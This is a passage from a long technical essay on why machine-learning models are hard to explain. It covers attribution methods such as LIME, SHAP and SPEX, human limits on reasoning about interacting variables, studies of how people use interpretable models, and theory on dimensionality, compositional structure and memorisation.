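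In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 variables. The model predicted well, but LIME couldn't separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. Many of LIME's scores were low, and nearly all were about equal.

Visani and colleagues blame the distance weights. LIME draws its samples from the whole range of the data and calculates distances before it narrows down the variables. With a hundred variables, all the samples are about equally far from the point being explained, as the coin-toss images were, so the fit is no longer local. This explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't prove it, because a model with a hundred overlapping variables might really have a hundred small effects. They advise reducing the number of variables before training the model. That may suit a bank with a hundred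 columns of financial data, but nobody can do it for a language model that has already processed a thousand words.

LIME can also give different explanations of the same decision, because each run draws new random inputs. A user who runs it only once won't notice.

### What a list of scores can guarantee

Suppose Anna asks whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the Shapley value of her income cannot reliably answer this for every model of a reasonably flexible kind. A positive value does not always mean that a slightly higher income would raise her score.

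Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as all past applicants. The term does not mean that the explanation is complete. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one variable each, every variable gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

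The theorem concerns a choice between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. Take any rule that decides between them by looking only at the scores. Its specificity is the chance that it correctly accepts the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Its sensitivity is the corresponding chance of detecting the second. The theorem states that

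specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof works even with a single variable. Suppose a model's score depends only on income, and Anna's income of 40,000 gives her a score of 0.5. Completeness and linearity then fix the attribution to income at 0.5 minus the average score over the baseline, which here is all applicants. Two models can both give Anna 0.5 even if the score rises with income between 35,000 and 45,000 in one and falls in the other. Their scores outside that range can be chosen so that each model's average over all applicants is 0.3. Income then gets +0.2 in both models, although a slightly higher income would raise Anna's score in one and lower it in the other.

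As the example shows, the theorem assumes that the variable can vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes a kind of model flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them these scores do give the right answer. The scores can mislead for flexible models because they depend on applicants far from Anna, while the question is about the model's behaviour near her. This argument does not rely on interactions between variables.

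This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could show which direction of change in a variable raises the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, most of which had around ten variables. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests covered only single pixels, so they don't settle whether a saliency map can highlight the right part of a picture.

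Anna's question is much simpler to answer, because the bank can run the model again with her income slightly higher and slightly lower. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running a model repeatedly works if there is a known limit on how steeply its output can change. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether small changes to ten pixels can move the output by 1 per cent, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. Their formula gives about five runs for the same test on a single variable. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together, so the curse of dimensionality still applies to questions about joint effects.

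### Models with few interactions

Parity is an artificial function, and a trained model might use only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. An analyst would then need to find only the few groups that matter, rather than examine all 2^n. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this assumption and applies it to language models with inputs of around 1,000 words. Earlier methods for scoring interactions were limited to about 20 input variables because they enumerated every group up to a chosen size.

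SPEX explains a model's output for one text. It replaces some of the words with a placeholder, runs the model, and records a number, such as the model's score for "this review is positive". Each word is either kept or masked, so for a text of n words, the function to explain has n yes/no variables and 2^n possible inputs. SPEX writes this function as a weighted sum of parities, one for each group of words, called its Fourier transform. If each word is equally likely to be kept or masked, the weights are the terms of the ANOVA decomposition in another notation. Parity on any number of bits has only two nonzero weights, one of them the constant.

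To find the large weights without trying every group, SPEX chooses its maskings in structured batches. A short calculation on a batch's outputs divides the 2^n weights among 256 bins and adds up the weights in each bin. If only a few weights are large, many bins will contain just one of them. To identify the group of words that weight belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. This reverses the sign of a weight if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. The small weights in the same bin will make some signs wrong, so SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications. Once it has identified a weight, it subtracts it from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another large weight on its own.

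With the settings used in the experiments, a 1,000-word text takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model. The text contains over eight trillion groups of five words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions that require a model to combine information from a text. The models were small, with at most about three billion parameters. For each text, they used the explanation to predict the model's output under 10,000 new random maskings. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. SPEX was up to about 20 per cent more accurate than methods that score words or sentences singly. In one of the question sets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. For one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three marked sentences.

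These are good results for a problem that looked hopeless because of the number of possible combinations, but they are averages over maskings of one text. A random masking removes about half of the words, so most of the test inputs are texts that nobody would write. The explanation also depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. When the model writes an answer, SPEX measures how likely the original answer remains, not what the model would write instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes among the open problems for language models which output to measure and whether to score words, sentences or documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a doubt about the comparison with human judgement. The human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations, so agreement shows that SPEX found the right items but not that people would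 combine them the same way.

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail if the model's interactions are not sparse. Even when they are sparse, the recovery guarantee holds, at the setting they used, only if the number of words in a group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A parity of twenty words falls outside the guarantee, although it has only two nonzero weights. They also report that only about 10^−100 per cent of the possible weights in their explanations were nonzero. With 2^1000 possible weights, even a billion nonzero ones would be a far smaller fraction than that, so the percentage does not show that the explanations were short.

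Running a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of computation. Several of the same researchers reduced the number of runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). When a group of words has a large weight, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the strongest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one word or image patch were also among the strongest. Decision trees pick up such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the model on masked inputs, then extracts the weights from the trees. Its explanations were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than scores for single variables.

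The 80 per cent figure comes from explanations that SPEX had already fitted well, so it is weak evidence about inputs where SPEX does badly. Butler and colleagues also found in simulations that the trees do worse when interactions are few but not nested. Exclusive-or is the simplest case of this, since the pair has a large weight and neither bit has any on its own. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) instead selects promising parts of an image and its text, then measures interactions only between pairs of those parts. This keeps the number of pairs manageable but can miss a pair if the first step leaves out one of its members.

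About 200 weights were enough for ProxySPEX to match the faithfulness of its full explanations of film reviews. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^256 groups of words in even the shortest of those reviews. But a reader still has to go through about 200 groups of words for one review, and the next review needs a new set of runs and a new list.

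## How many interacting variables can a person follow?

A patient reader can work through a list of 200 groups of words one group at a time, though it is tedious. A single group of five words whose effects all depend on each other is harder in a different way, because the reader has to consider all five together. Psychologists have measured how many variables people can combine like this and put the limit at about four. Some machine-learning researchers use this figure to argue that explanations must be very small, but the experiments support a narrower claim.

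### Reading interactions off bar graphs

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics sets of bar graphs that showed how two to five fictitious variables jointly affected an outcome. Each set came with an incomplete verbal description of the interaction, which participants had to complete to match the graphs.

Suppose a bar graph shows a bank's approval rates. A larger debt lowers the rate by 10 percentage points for people who have been in their jobs for years and by 30 points for people who are new to theirs. This is a two-way interaction, and to see it the reader has to compare two differences between bars. The interaction becomes three-way if the gap between those two drops is larger for people who have missed payments. With two values per variable, the graph needs eight bars for three variables, 16 for four and 32 for five. The University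 of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the experiment, describes a four-way interaction as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and on five-way problems the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The sample was small, but the thirty participants were academics, who probably read more graphs than most people do, so a broader sample would be unlikely to do better.

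People often cope with many items by chunking, which means treating several as one. A familiar subject makes chunking easy, but the task used fictitious variables, so participants didn't have that help. Interactions also prevent people from dealing with the variables one at a time.

### Relational complexity

The experiment tested a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, had set out earlier. They argued that what limits reasoning is the number of variables a person has to relate to each other in one step, rather than the number of items in the whole task. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all together. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

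In relational complexity theory, the complexity of a task is the number of interacting variables that a person must represent at once in its hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available to people. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, it is a relation between two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, there are three variables. If hunger also makes you extravagant unless you are really poor, there are four. Based on earlier studies of working memory, the theory sets a soft limit for adults of about one relation between four variables at a time.

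The restaurant is one of the four variables, so only three factors determine the choice. The bar graphs for a four-way interaction show four factors and an outcome, yet the press release describes them as a four-dimensional task, without counting the outcome. Anyone who applies the limit to a machine-learning model therefore has to decide whether the output counts as one of the four variables.

Memory research gives some support to the idea that relations are harder to keep in mind than items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They still knew the words but had lost track of which belonged where. A loan officer with a long list of rules might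 similarly remember all the thresholds but attach one to the wrong variable.

### When chunking works

Halford, Wilson and Phillips describe two ways around the limit. People can split a task into steps and do them in turn, or they can chunk several variables into one. The loan model's rule involves income, debt and months in the current job, but a loan officer can chunk income and debt into a single ratio. The ratio must then be below 40 per cent, or below 20 per cent for people new in their jobs. But chunking makes the relations inside a chunk inaccessible. Someone who knows only that Ben's ratio is 30 per cent can't tell him how much debt to pay off. They need his income of 40,000 to work out that his debt must fall from 12,000 to below 8,000.

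Good notation can make it easier to split a problem into small steps. One of the theory's examples is the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Most people find this surprisingly hard. If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Anyone who has learned some algebra can solve this in small steps to get x = 4, which is Wednesday.

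Pencil and paper would also help with the bar graphs. To calculate a five-way interaction from 32 bars, a person can subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract the 16 results in pairs, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to critics by Halford and his co-authors, argues that a person can check a proportion by working out two ratios in turn, but has to grasp the whole structure to plan this procedure or to understand why it is valid. Likewise, someone who follows the steps for the 31 subtractions will get the right number but may not understand what it means.

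Whether chunking works depends on the function. A group of variables can become one chunk if a short summary of the group is enough for the rest of the calculation. For example, ten 0/1 variables can be split into two groups of five, each with 32 possible settings. If the function is parity, only whether each group contains an odd number of 1s matters. The result depends on all ten variables jointly, but a person can work through them one at a time and keep track of a single bit.

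Now suppose that coin tosses determined the output for each of the 1,024 combinations. Two settings of the first group are interchangeable only if they give the same output for all 32 settings of the second. The chance that any of the 496 pairs meets this condition is about 1 in 9 million. Any summary of the first group would almost certainly lose information that affects the output, so chunking doesn't help. Here too all the variables matter jointly, but this time a person has to consider them all at once or look up the answer in a table.

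The same condition determines whether a team can divide the work. Nobody needs to understand every part of an airliner, because the engineers who design the wings need to know only a few things about the engines, such as their weight and thrust. If every detail of the engines changed how every detail of the wings behaved, adding engineers would not help much.

Chunking also makes the theory harder to test. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and splitting could become "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". If somebody solves a problem with seven interacting variables, a defender of the limit can always say that the person must have chunked some of them. Halford and his co-authors replied that people cannot take interacting variables one at a time, and that researchers should establish separately how people do a task before counting its variables.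 Tasks built to prevent chunking, like the bar graphs, partly meet the objection, but they exclude the main way people understand anything complicated.

### From four variables to small explanations

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) use the psychological limit to argue for small explanations of classifiers. One kind of explanation is a set of input variables whose values determine the output, whatever the other variables are. Such sets are often too large to be practical, which Koriche and Bounia attribute to people being able to process only "four or five" interacting variables, though the academics did no better than chance with five. They therefore fix the size of the set in advance and look for the variables that come closest to determining the output.

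Limiting the size of an explanation is sensible, but the number of variables is a poor measure of how hard it is to follow. Suppose a bank approves an applicant only if all ten conditions on a checklist hold. In the ANOVA decomposition, this rule has an interaction of order ten, because each condition matters only when the other nine hold. Yet any clerk can follow the rule by checking the conditions one at a time. The same clerk might be unable to follow a relation among five variables that cannot be broken into such steps. Unlike interaction order, relational complexity accounts for this difference because it depends on the hardest step.

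The bar-graph experiment is good evidence that people cannot take in an arbitrary joint effect of five variables at once. They may still be able to understand a model with more than four interacting inputs if its behaviour divides into parts they can summarise. People may also find it hard to notice when they are overloaded. Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out. The analyst made this kind of mistake in the first rule for the loan model, which ignored new jobs.

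### What people notice in a graph

Even a good picture may not get around the limit. Vision can process far more at once than deliberate reasoning can, but people can still miss a relation in a very simple picture. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. The bars for the improbable comparison were close together in one version and further apart in the other.

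| Improbable pattern | Missed, bars apart | Missed, bars close |
|---|---|---|
| A phone battery lasts longer under a harder task | 58% | 32% |
| A larger meal has fewer calories | 54% | 24% |
| A child shrinks (three ages shown) | 46% | 13% |
| A child shrinks (two ages shown) | 44% | 0% |

The first three rows come from 180 people, before exclusions for unreliable answers. Each person saw one graph. The last row comes from an exploratory follow-up with 40 more people. The graphs had only four bars, except in the third row.

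These people could have understood that a child had shrunk if someone had pointed it out. They missed it because four values allow six comparisons between pairs, and 15 seconds wasn't enough to make and interpret them all. The layout largely determined which comparisons they made, so whoever designs a chart of a model's behaviour influences what its readers will find. That helps if the designer already knows what is important, but an analyst looking for an unknown exception doesn't know that yet.

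### Predicting what a model will do

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it enables people to predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The models estimated New York apartment prices. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some participants saw a model that used two input variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. Another group had no model.

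The two-variable formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, then subtracted 260,000 dollars. The eight-variable formula was also a plain sum, with no interactions between variables. Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for eleven of the twelve, so any difference between the groups on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

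People who saw the two-variable formula predicted the model's output most accurately. Judging by the test statistic, their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other three groups with a model. People who saw the eight-variable formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula, although they had all the information they needed to calculate the prediction exactly. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a typical American level, gave the same results.

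The limit of four variables doesn't explain this, because neither formula has interactions. Anyone could have calculated the eight-variable prediction with a calculator, but that was too much work for a session that paid $2.50. People may use an explanation much less than they could.

Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use it better. Those who saw the two-variable formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-variable model without its formula, although most would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions. Participants also saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about 1.5 million dollars because it added so much to the price for each bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this overpricing less than people who couldn't.

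Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formulas overloaded people and distracted them from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula did make them worse, but the effect largely disappeared when a message warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. That experiment used only the two-variable model, and anyone can keep track of two numbers, so the problem seems to be where people direct their attention, as it was with the shrinking child.

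The researchers themselves could see from the formula that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, so they gave the invented apartment too many. Unlike the participants, they were looking for a way to make the model fail.

### Explanations of language models

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and researchers test these in a similar way. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. If the bank explains that it refused Ben because his debt was too high for someone new in his job, the explanation already states the answer to a forward test. In a counterfactual test, people might have to predict the bank's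 decision if Ben had been in his job for a year, which requires some understanding of the rule.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests a model's own explanations by having people and language models predict its behavior before and after seeing the explanations. Without this comparison, a high score might only mean that the model was easy to predict.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model may predict correctly by solving the task itself, without using the explanation, so a useless explanation can get a good score. Even a model that relied on the explanation would be a doubtful substitute for a person, because there is no evidence that language models have trouble with the same number of interacting variables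 as the academics did.

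## Why can models learn in such spaces, and why is the result still complicated?

People lose track of an arbitrary joint effect at about five variables, but training routinely produces accurate models with thousands of input variables. Training can do this from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs only because real problems have structure that it exploits. If people could exploit the same structure, explaining a model might be no harder than training one.

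### How many examples does learning take?

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast the error can shrink when all we know about a function is that it is smooth. Let d be the number of input variables and s the smoothness, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function before the result becomes jagged. With n examples, the best possible average squared error shrinks in proportion to

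n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

No method achieves a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. If we ignore the constant of proportionality, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10^(2 + d/s) examples.

| Input variables | Examples needed at s = 1 | Examples needed at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 160 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 250 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 784 | 10^786 | about 10^159 |

A model with ten variables, like the bank's, would need a trillion examples at s = 1, over a hundred times the number of people alive. The constants could change these figures substantially, but the trend is reliable. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples with one variable and 64 times as many with ten.

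Smoothness can make up for dimension, because d and s enter the last formula only as the ratio d/s. Bellman and Dreyfus relied on this when they replaced their grid with a polynomial. But a function of 784 pixels would have to be extraordinarily smooth for the required number of examples to be realistic.

Deep neural networks are subject to the same limit. Several research groups have shown that suitable networks reach Stone's rate, but *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) points out that these networks still suffer from the curse unless the function has some further structure. The simplest such structure is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable. Learning then proceeds at the rate for a single variable, so about a thousand examples are enough at s = 1 however many variables there are. (The ignored constant may still grow with their number.)

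A sum of separate effects is easy both to learn and to explain. Most interesting models have interactions, though, so their success must come from other kinds of structure, which are much less helpful for explaining them.

### Intrinsic dimension

Photographs may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. One widely used dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures differ in the position of the camera, which takes two numbers to describe, and in the lighting, which takes one. Three numbers therefore determine all 4,096 pixels, and researchers generally take the dataset's intrinsic dimension to be 3.

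Nobody has a list of such controls for ordinary photographs, so researchers estimate the dimension from distances between data points. Suppose we count the points within some small distance of a given point. Doubling that distance doubles the count if the data lies along a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. This rapid growth is why a point's neighbours in high dimensions are nearly all at the same distance from it.

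The simplest estimate of the dimension is 1/ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the distances from an image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimate is about 1.4 if the second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, and about 20 if it is 5 per cent farther away. An estimate from a single image is unreliable, so the method averages the logarithms over many images before taking the reciprocal. It can also use more than two neighbours.

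In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied this method to well-known image collections, using 3 to 20 neighbours.

| Images | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

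Pope and colleagues also tested whether this dimension matters for learning. They used a network that generates pictures from a list of 128 numbers. If most of the numbers stay at zero and the rest are random, the pictures can vary in only as many ways as there are free numbers. Classifiers trained to tell two breeds of dog apart needed more training pictures when more numbers were free. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side hardly changed how many were needed.

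The experiment is good evidence that intrinsic dimension matters more for learning than the number of pixels. The estimates for real photographs are much less certain, and probably too low. When all 128 numbers were free, the method gave a dimension between 20 and 32, about the same as with 64 free. Those pictures may really vary in fewer than 128 ways, but another test avoids this ambiguity. The researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 2,560 independent directions, which guarantees at least 2,560 dimensions, and the estimates were between 136 and 197. With 256 directions, they were only 20 to 28. Pope and colleagues suspect that there were too few images and that the photographs' own variation masked the noise. Given these underestimates, an estimate of 43 for ImageNet doesn't rule out a true dimension in the hundreds.

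Other methods give different answers. Pope and colleagues got values from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10, depending on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on MNIST's images of the digit 1 and got values from 7.9 to 84.7. For the sculpted face, where the answer should be 3, the same methods gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. The true value for photographs isn't known, which makes it hard to choose between methods, as *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (2025) notes.

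Even the lowest estimate of ImageNet's dimension, 26, leaves much of the success of learning unexplained. At that dimension and with s = 1, Stone's formula gives a requirement of 10^28 examples, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet task is to predict a category rather than a number, but the gap is so large that image classifiers must also be benefiting from something other than low dimension.

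A low intrinsic dimension helps even less with explaining a model. Ten values for each of 26 dimensions still make 10^26 combinations. An explanation also requires knowing what the dimensions are. We can name them for the sculpted face (camera position and lighting), but for ImageNet the method estimates only how many there are. A full account would have to include the function that turns 150,528 pixel values into those 26 numbers, and that function may be as complicated as the rest of the model. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about learning in *Position*. If the data lies on a surface with few dimensions, learning a function on that surface is easy, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can efficiently find a faithful map to the surface for complex data.

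Olah doubts that the set of realistic inputs has a low dimension, though he was once quite invested in the idea of explaining a network only over such inputs. He argues that in any photograph, an arbitrary object could come into view from any side, such as a dog's nose at the left edge or a bicycle wheel at the bottom. Each of these many possibilities is another direction in which the photograph can change and still be realistic.

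Olah's argument is informal and doesn't yield a number, but is compatible with the low estimates. A collection of a million photographs will contain hardly any pairs that differ only by a bicycle wheel at the edge. A method that measures distances between neighbours can't detect a direction in which no two neighbours differ. The collection could therefore appear to have 40 dimensions even if the set of all photographs people might take has thousands.

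### Functions built from small parts

The function itself can also have structure that makes it easy to learn. Suppose the bank also lends to shops and makes each decision in seven steps, using eight input variables.

| Step | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | price 5; items sold 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Costs | wages 50,000; rent 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Interest | loan 200,000; rate 10% | 20,000 |
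| Reserves | savings 15,000; other debts 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Profit | revenue; costs | 30,000 |
| Amount to find | interest; reserves | 15,000 |
| Decision | profit; amount to find | approve |

The bank approves the loan if the profit covers the amount the shop has to pay. The decision depends jointly on all eight variables. If each variable takes a hundred values, a table of the whole function has 10^16 entries. But the function can be computed in seven steps with two inputs each. If we round the intermediate results to a hundred levels, the table for each step has 10,000 entries, and the seven tables together have 70,000.

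Danhofer and colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from parts that each take at most a small, constant number of inputs, and if the number of parts grows no faster than some fixed power of d. The shop rule is an example, with eight variables and seven parts that take two inputs each.

A deep network can copy this arrangement, with early layers computing the first steps and later layers combining the results. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues proved in 2017 that a deep network that follows the structure of such a function can approximate it to within ε using on the order of d × ε^(−2) parameters, if each part of the function has two inputs. A network with one inner layer may need on the order of ε^(−d). For eight variables (d = 8) and an error of 0.1, that is 800 parameters for the deep network and 100 million for the other, ignoring constants.

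The number of examples needed falls in a similar way. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) showed that sparsely connected deep networks can come close to the best possible rate for functions made of parts, while wavelets, an older way to approximate functions, cannot. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) showed that the rate for ordinary, fully connected networks depends on the largest number of inputs to any one part instead of the total number of variables. With that smaller number, Stone's formula gives 10^4 examples instead of 10^10 for the shop rule at s = 1.

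The person explaining the shop rule benefits just as much, because every intermediate result has a familiar name and each step relates two quantities to a third, so nobody has to think about eight variables at once.

Few models come with such a list of steps, but Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. This is because a computer program can be rewritten as a circuit of logic gates, each with only a few inputs. The result covers practically any function that people will ever compute, even encryption, which cryptographers design so that outsiders can't find any pattern. Compositional sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee an understandable explanation. The bank's original loan network amounts to about 6,200 steps of arithmetic, each with at most two inputs, and a clerk could follow any one of them without understanding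 what the network does.

Even if a small circuit can compute a function, a model may not be able to learn that function efficiently from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that if secure one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs. The functions that networks learn must therefore be easier to learn than the worst case.

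One easier class is the staircase functions, such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each variable is +1 or −1. Each term adds one variable to the term before. Training can pick up the effect of x₁ first, then x₁x₂, and then the product of all three. If the function were only x₁x₂x₃, which is parity in another notation, there would be no partial effect to start from. An analyst who is searching for interactions can climb the same staircase, so this is a case where being easy to learn and being easy to explain seem to go together.

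Models are also hard to explain because most functions can be split into parts in more than one way. Even a sum of eight numbers can be grouped in 135,135 ways if the additions are done two at a time. An accountant would add wages to rent and savings to investments, but a network that added wages to savings would get the same total. Danhofer and colleagues say it is an open question which of the possible arrangements a network learns, and why. An analyst may therefore find a sensible way to compute a model's output that differs from the way the model computes it.

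The evidence that real data has this kind of structure is mostly indirect. Images and language seem to consist of parts made of smaller parts, and deep networks do well on them. But *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a study of how locality and compositionality help deep learning, says that researchers still lack a quantitative understanding of how much such a hierarchy improves learning.

### Readable code and readable data

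The trained model can be obscure even if the structure is there, the bank publishes its training program and anyone may look through the data. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity in algorithms that classify or rank people and things. The first is secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from the way machine learning works at the scale at which it is useful, and it affects even experts with full access. Burrell argues that the code can be readable and the data open to inspection, yet the interplay between them produces a result that nobody can follow. Her examples include a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits.

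A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email and blocks the email if the total is high enough. The program is a few lines long, and anyone can read the emails it learned from. But training sets all the weights together, so the weight of one word depends on which other words appear with it. If "prize" and "winner" nearly always occur together in the training spam, a weight of 4 for "prize" and 0 for "winner" fits those emails about as well as 2 for each, so "winner" could end up with no weight.

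Now suppose someone adds a thousand ordinary emails from a chess club that awards prizes to the training data. Training will probably lower the weight of "prize" and raise the weights of words unrelated to chess, so that the filter still catches the same spam. Anyone can check a single decision with a calculator, because this filter has no interactions between its input variables. But with several thousand words, someone who reads the code and the emails won't learn much about why a particular word has its weight.

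A network that recognises digits from 784 pixels, with 50 units in its first inner layer, has 39,200 weights in that layer alone. It is easy to print each unit's weights as a 28 by 28 picture. A person might describe a 7 as a horizontal bar with a slanting stroke below it, and hope to find a unit for each. Training rewards only correct answers, so the units don't have to correspond to bars or strokes, and the pictures often look like blotches.

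Long explanations become likely when the data has many irregularities and the model also has room to store them. A spam filter of this sort remains a weighted sum no matter how subtle the emails are, because it can't represent anything else. Conversely, a large network trained on decisions that follow the seven steps of the shop rule might compute something close to those steps, at least for typical shops.

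### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

A model may have to store irregularities to be accurate. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) starts from the fact that a category such as "bird" mixes many subpopulations, which differ in species, viewpoint and surroundings. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will contain only one example of some of the rare subpopulations.

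Suppose a training set of 50,000 images includes one picture of a kiwi, and nothing in the other pictures would lead a model to call it a bird. Memorising this picture is worthwhile if kiwis make up about one in 50,000 of the images the model will later classify, but practically useless if they make up one in a billion. A single example isn't enough to determine which is true. Feldman showed that an algorithm therefore has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones to get close to the best possible accuracy.

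He also defines memorisation precisely, by comparing how often the model gives an example's label when it is trained many times with that example and many times without it. The label counts as memorised if the difference is large, say more than 0.5.

In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 kinds of input, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only example of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best algorithm is wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

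That 17 per cent comes to 8,500 examples. If a model has memorised them because no general rule predicts their labels, a complete explanation has to account for each one. An explanation that left them out might still be faithful for the great majority of inputs, like the analyst's first rule for the loan model, but it would be wrong about the unusual people and objects that someone is most likely to want explained. Feldman adds that the subpopulations need not match any category that people recognise, so the exceptions may also be hard to describe.

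Some evidence suggests that real networks behave this way. Networks trained by standard methods can reach over 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet's training images even after researchers assign all the labels at random, so they can memorise a great many arbitrary labels. Privacy-preserving training limits the influence of any one example, which prevents networks from memorising individual labels. In a comparison that Feldman cites, models trained this way reached 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2 and 92.8 per cent for the same models with ordinary training. Privacy-preserving training also adds noise, which may account for part of the gap.

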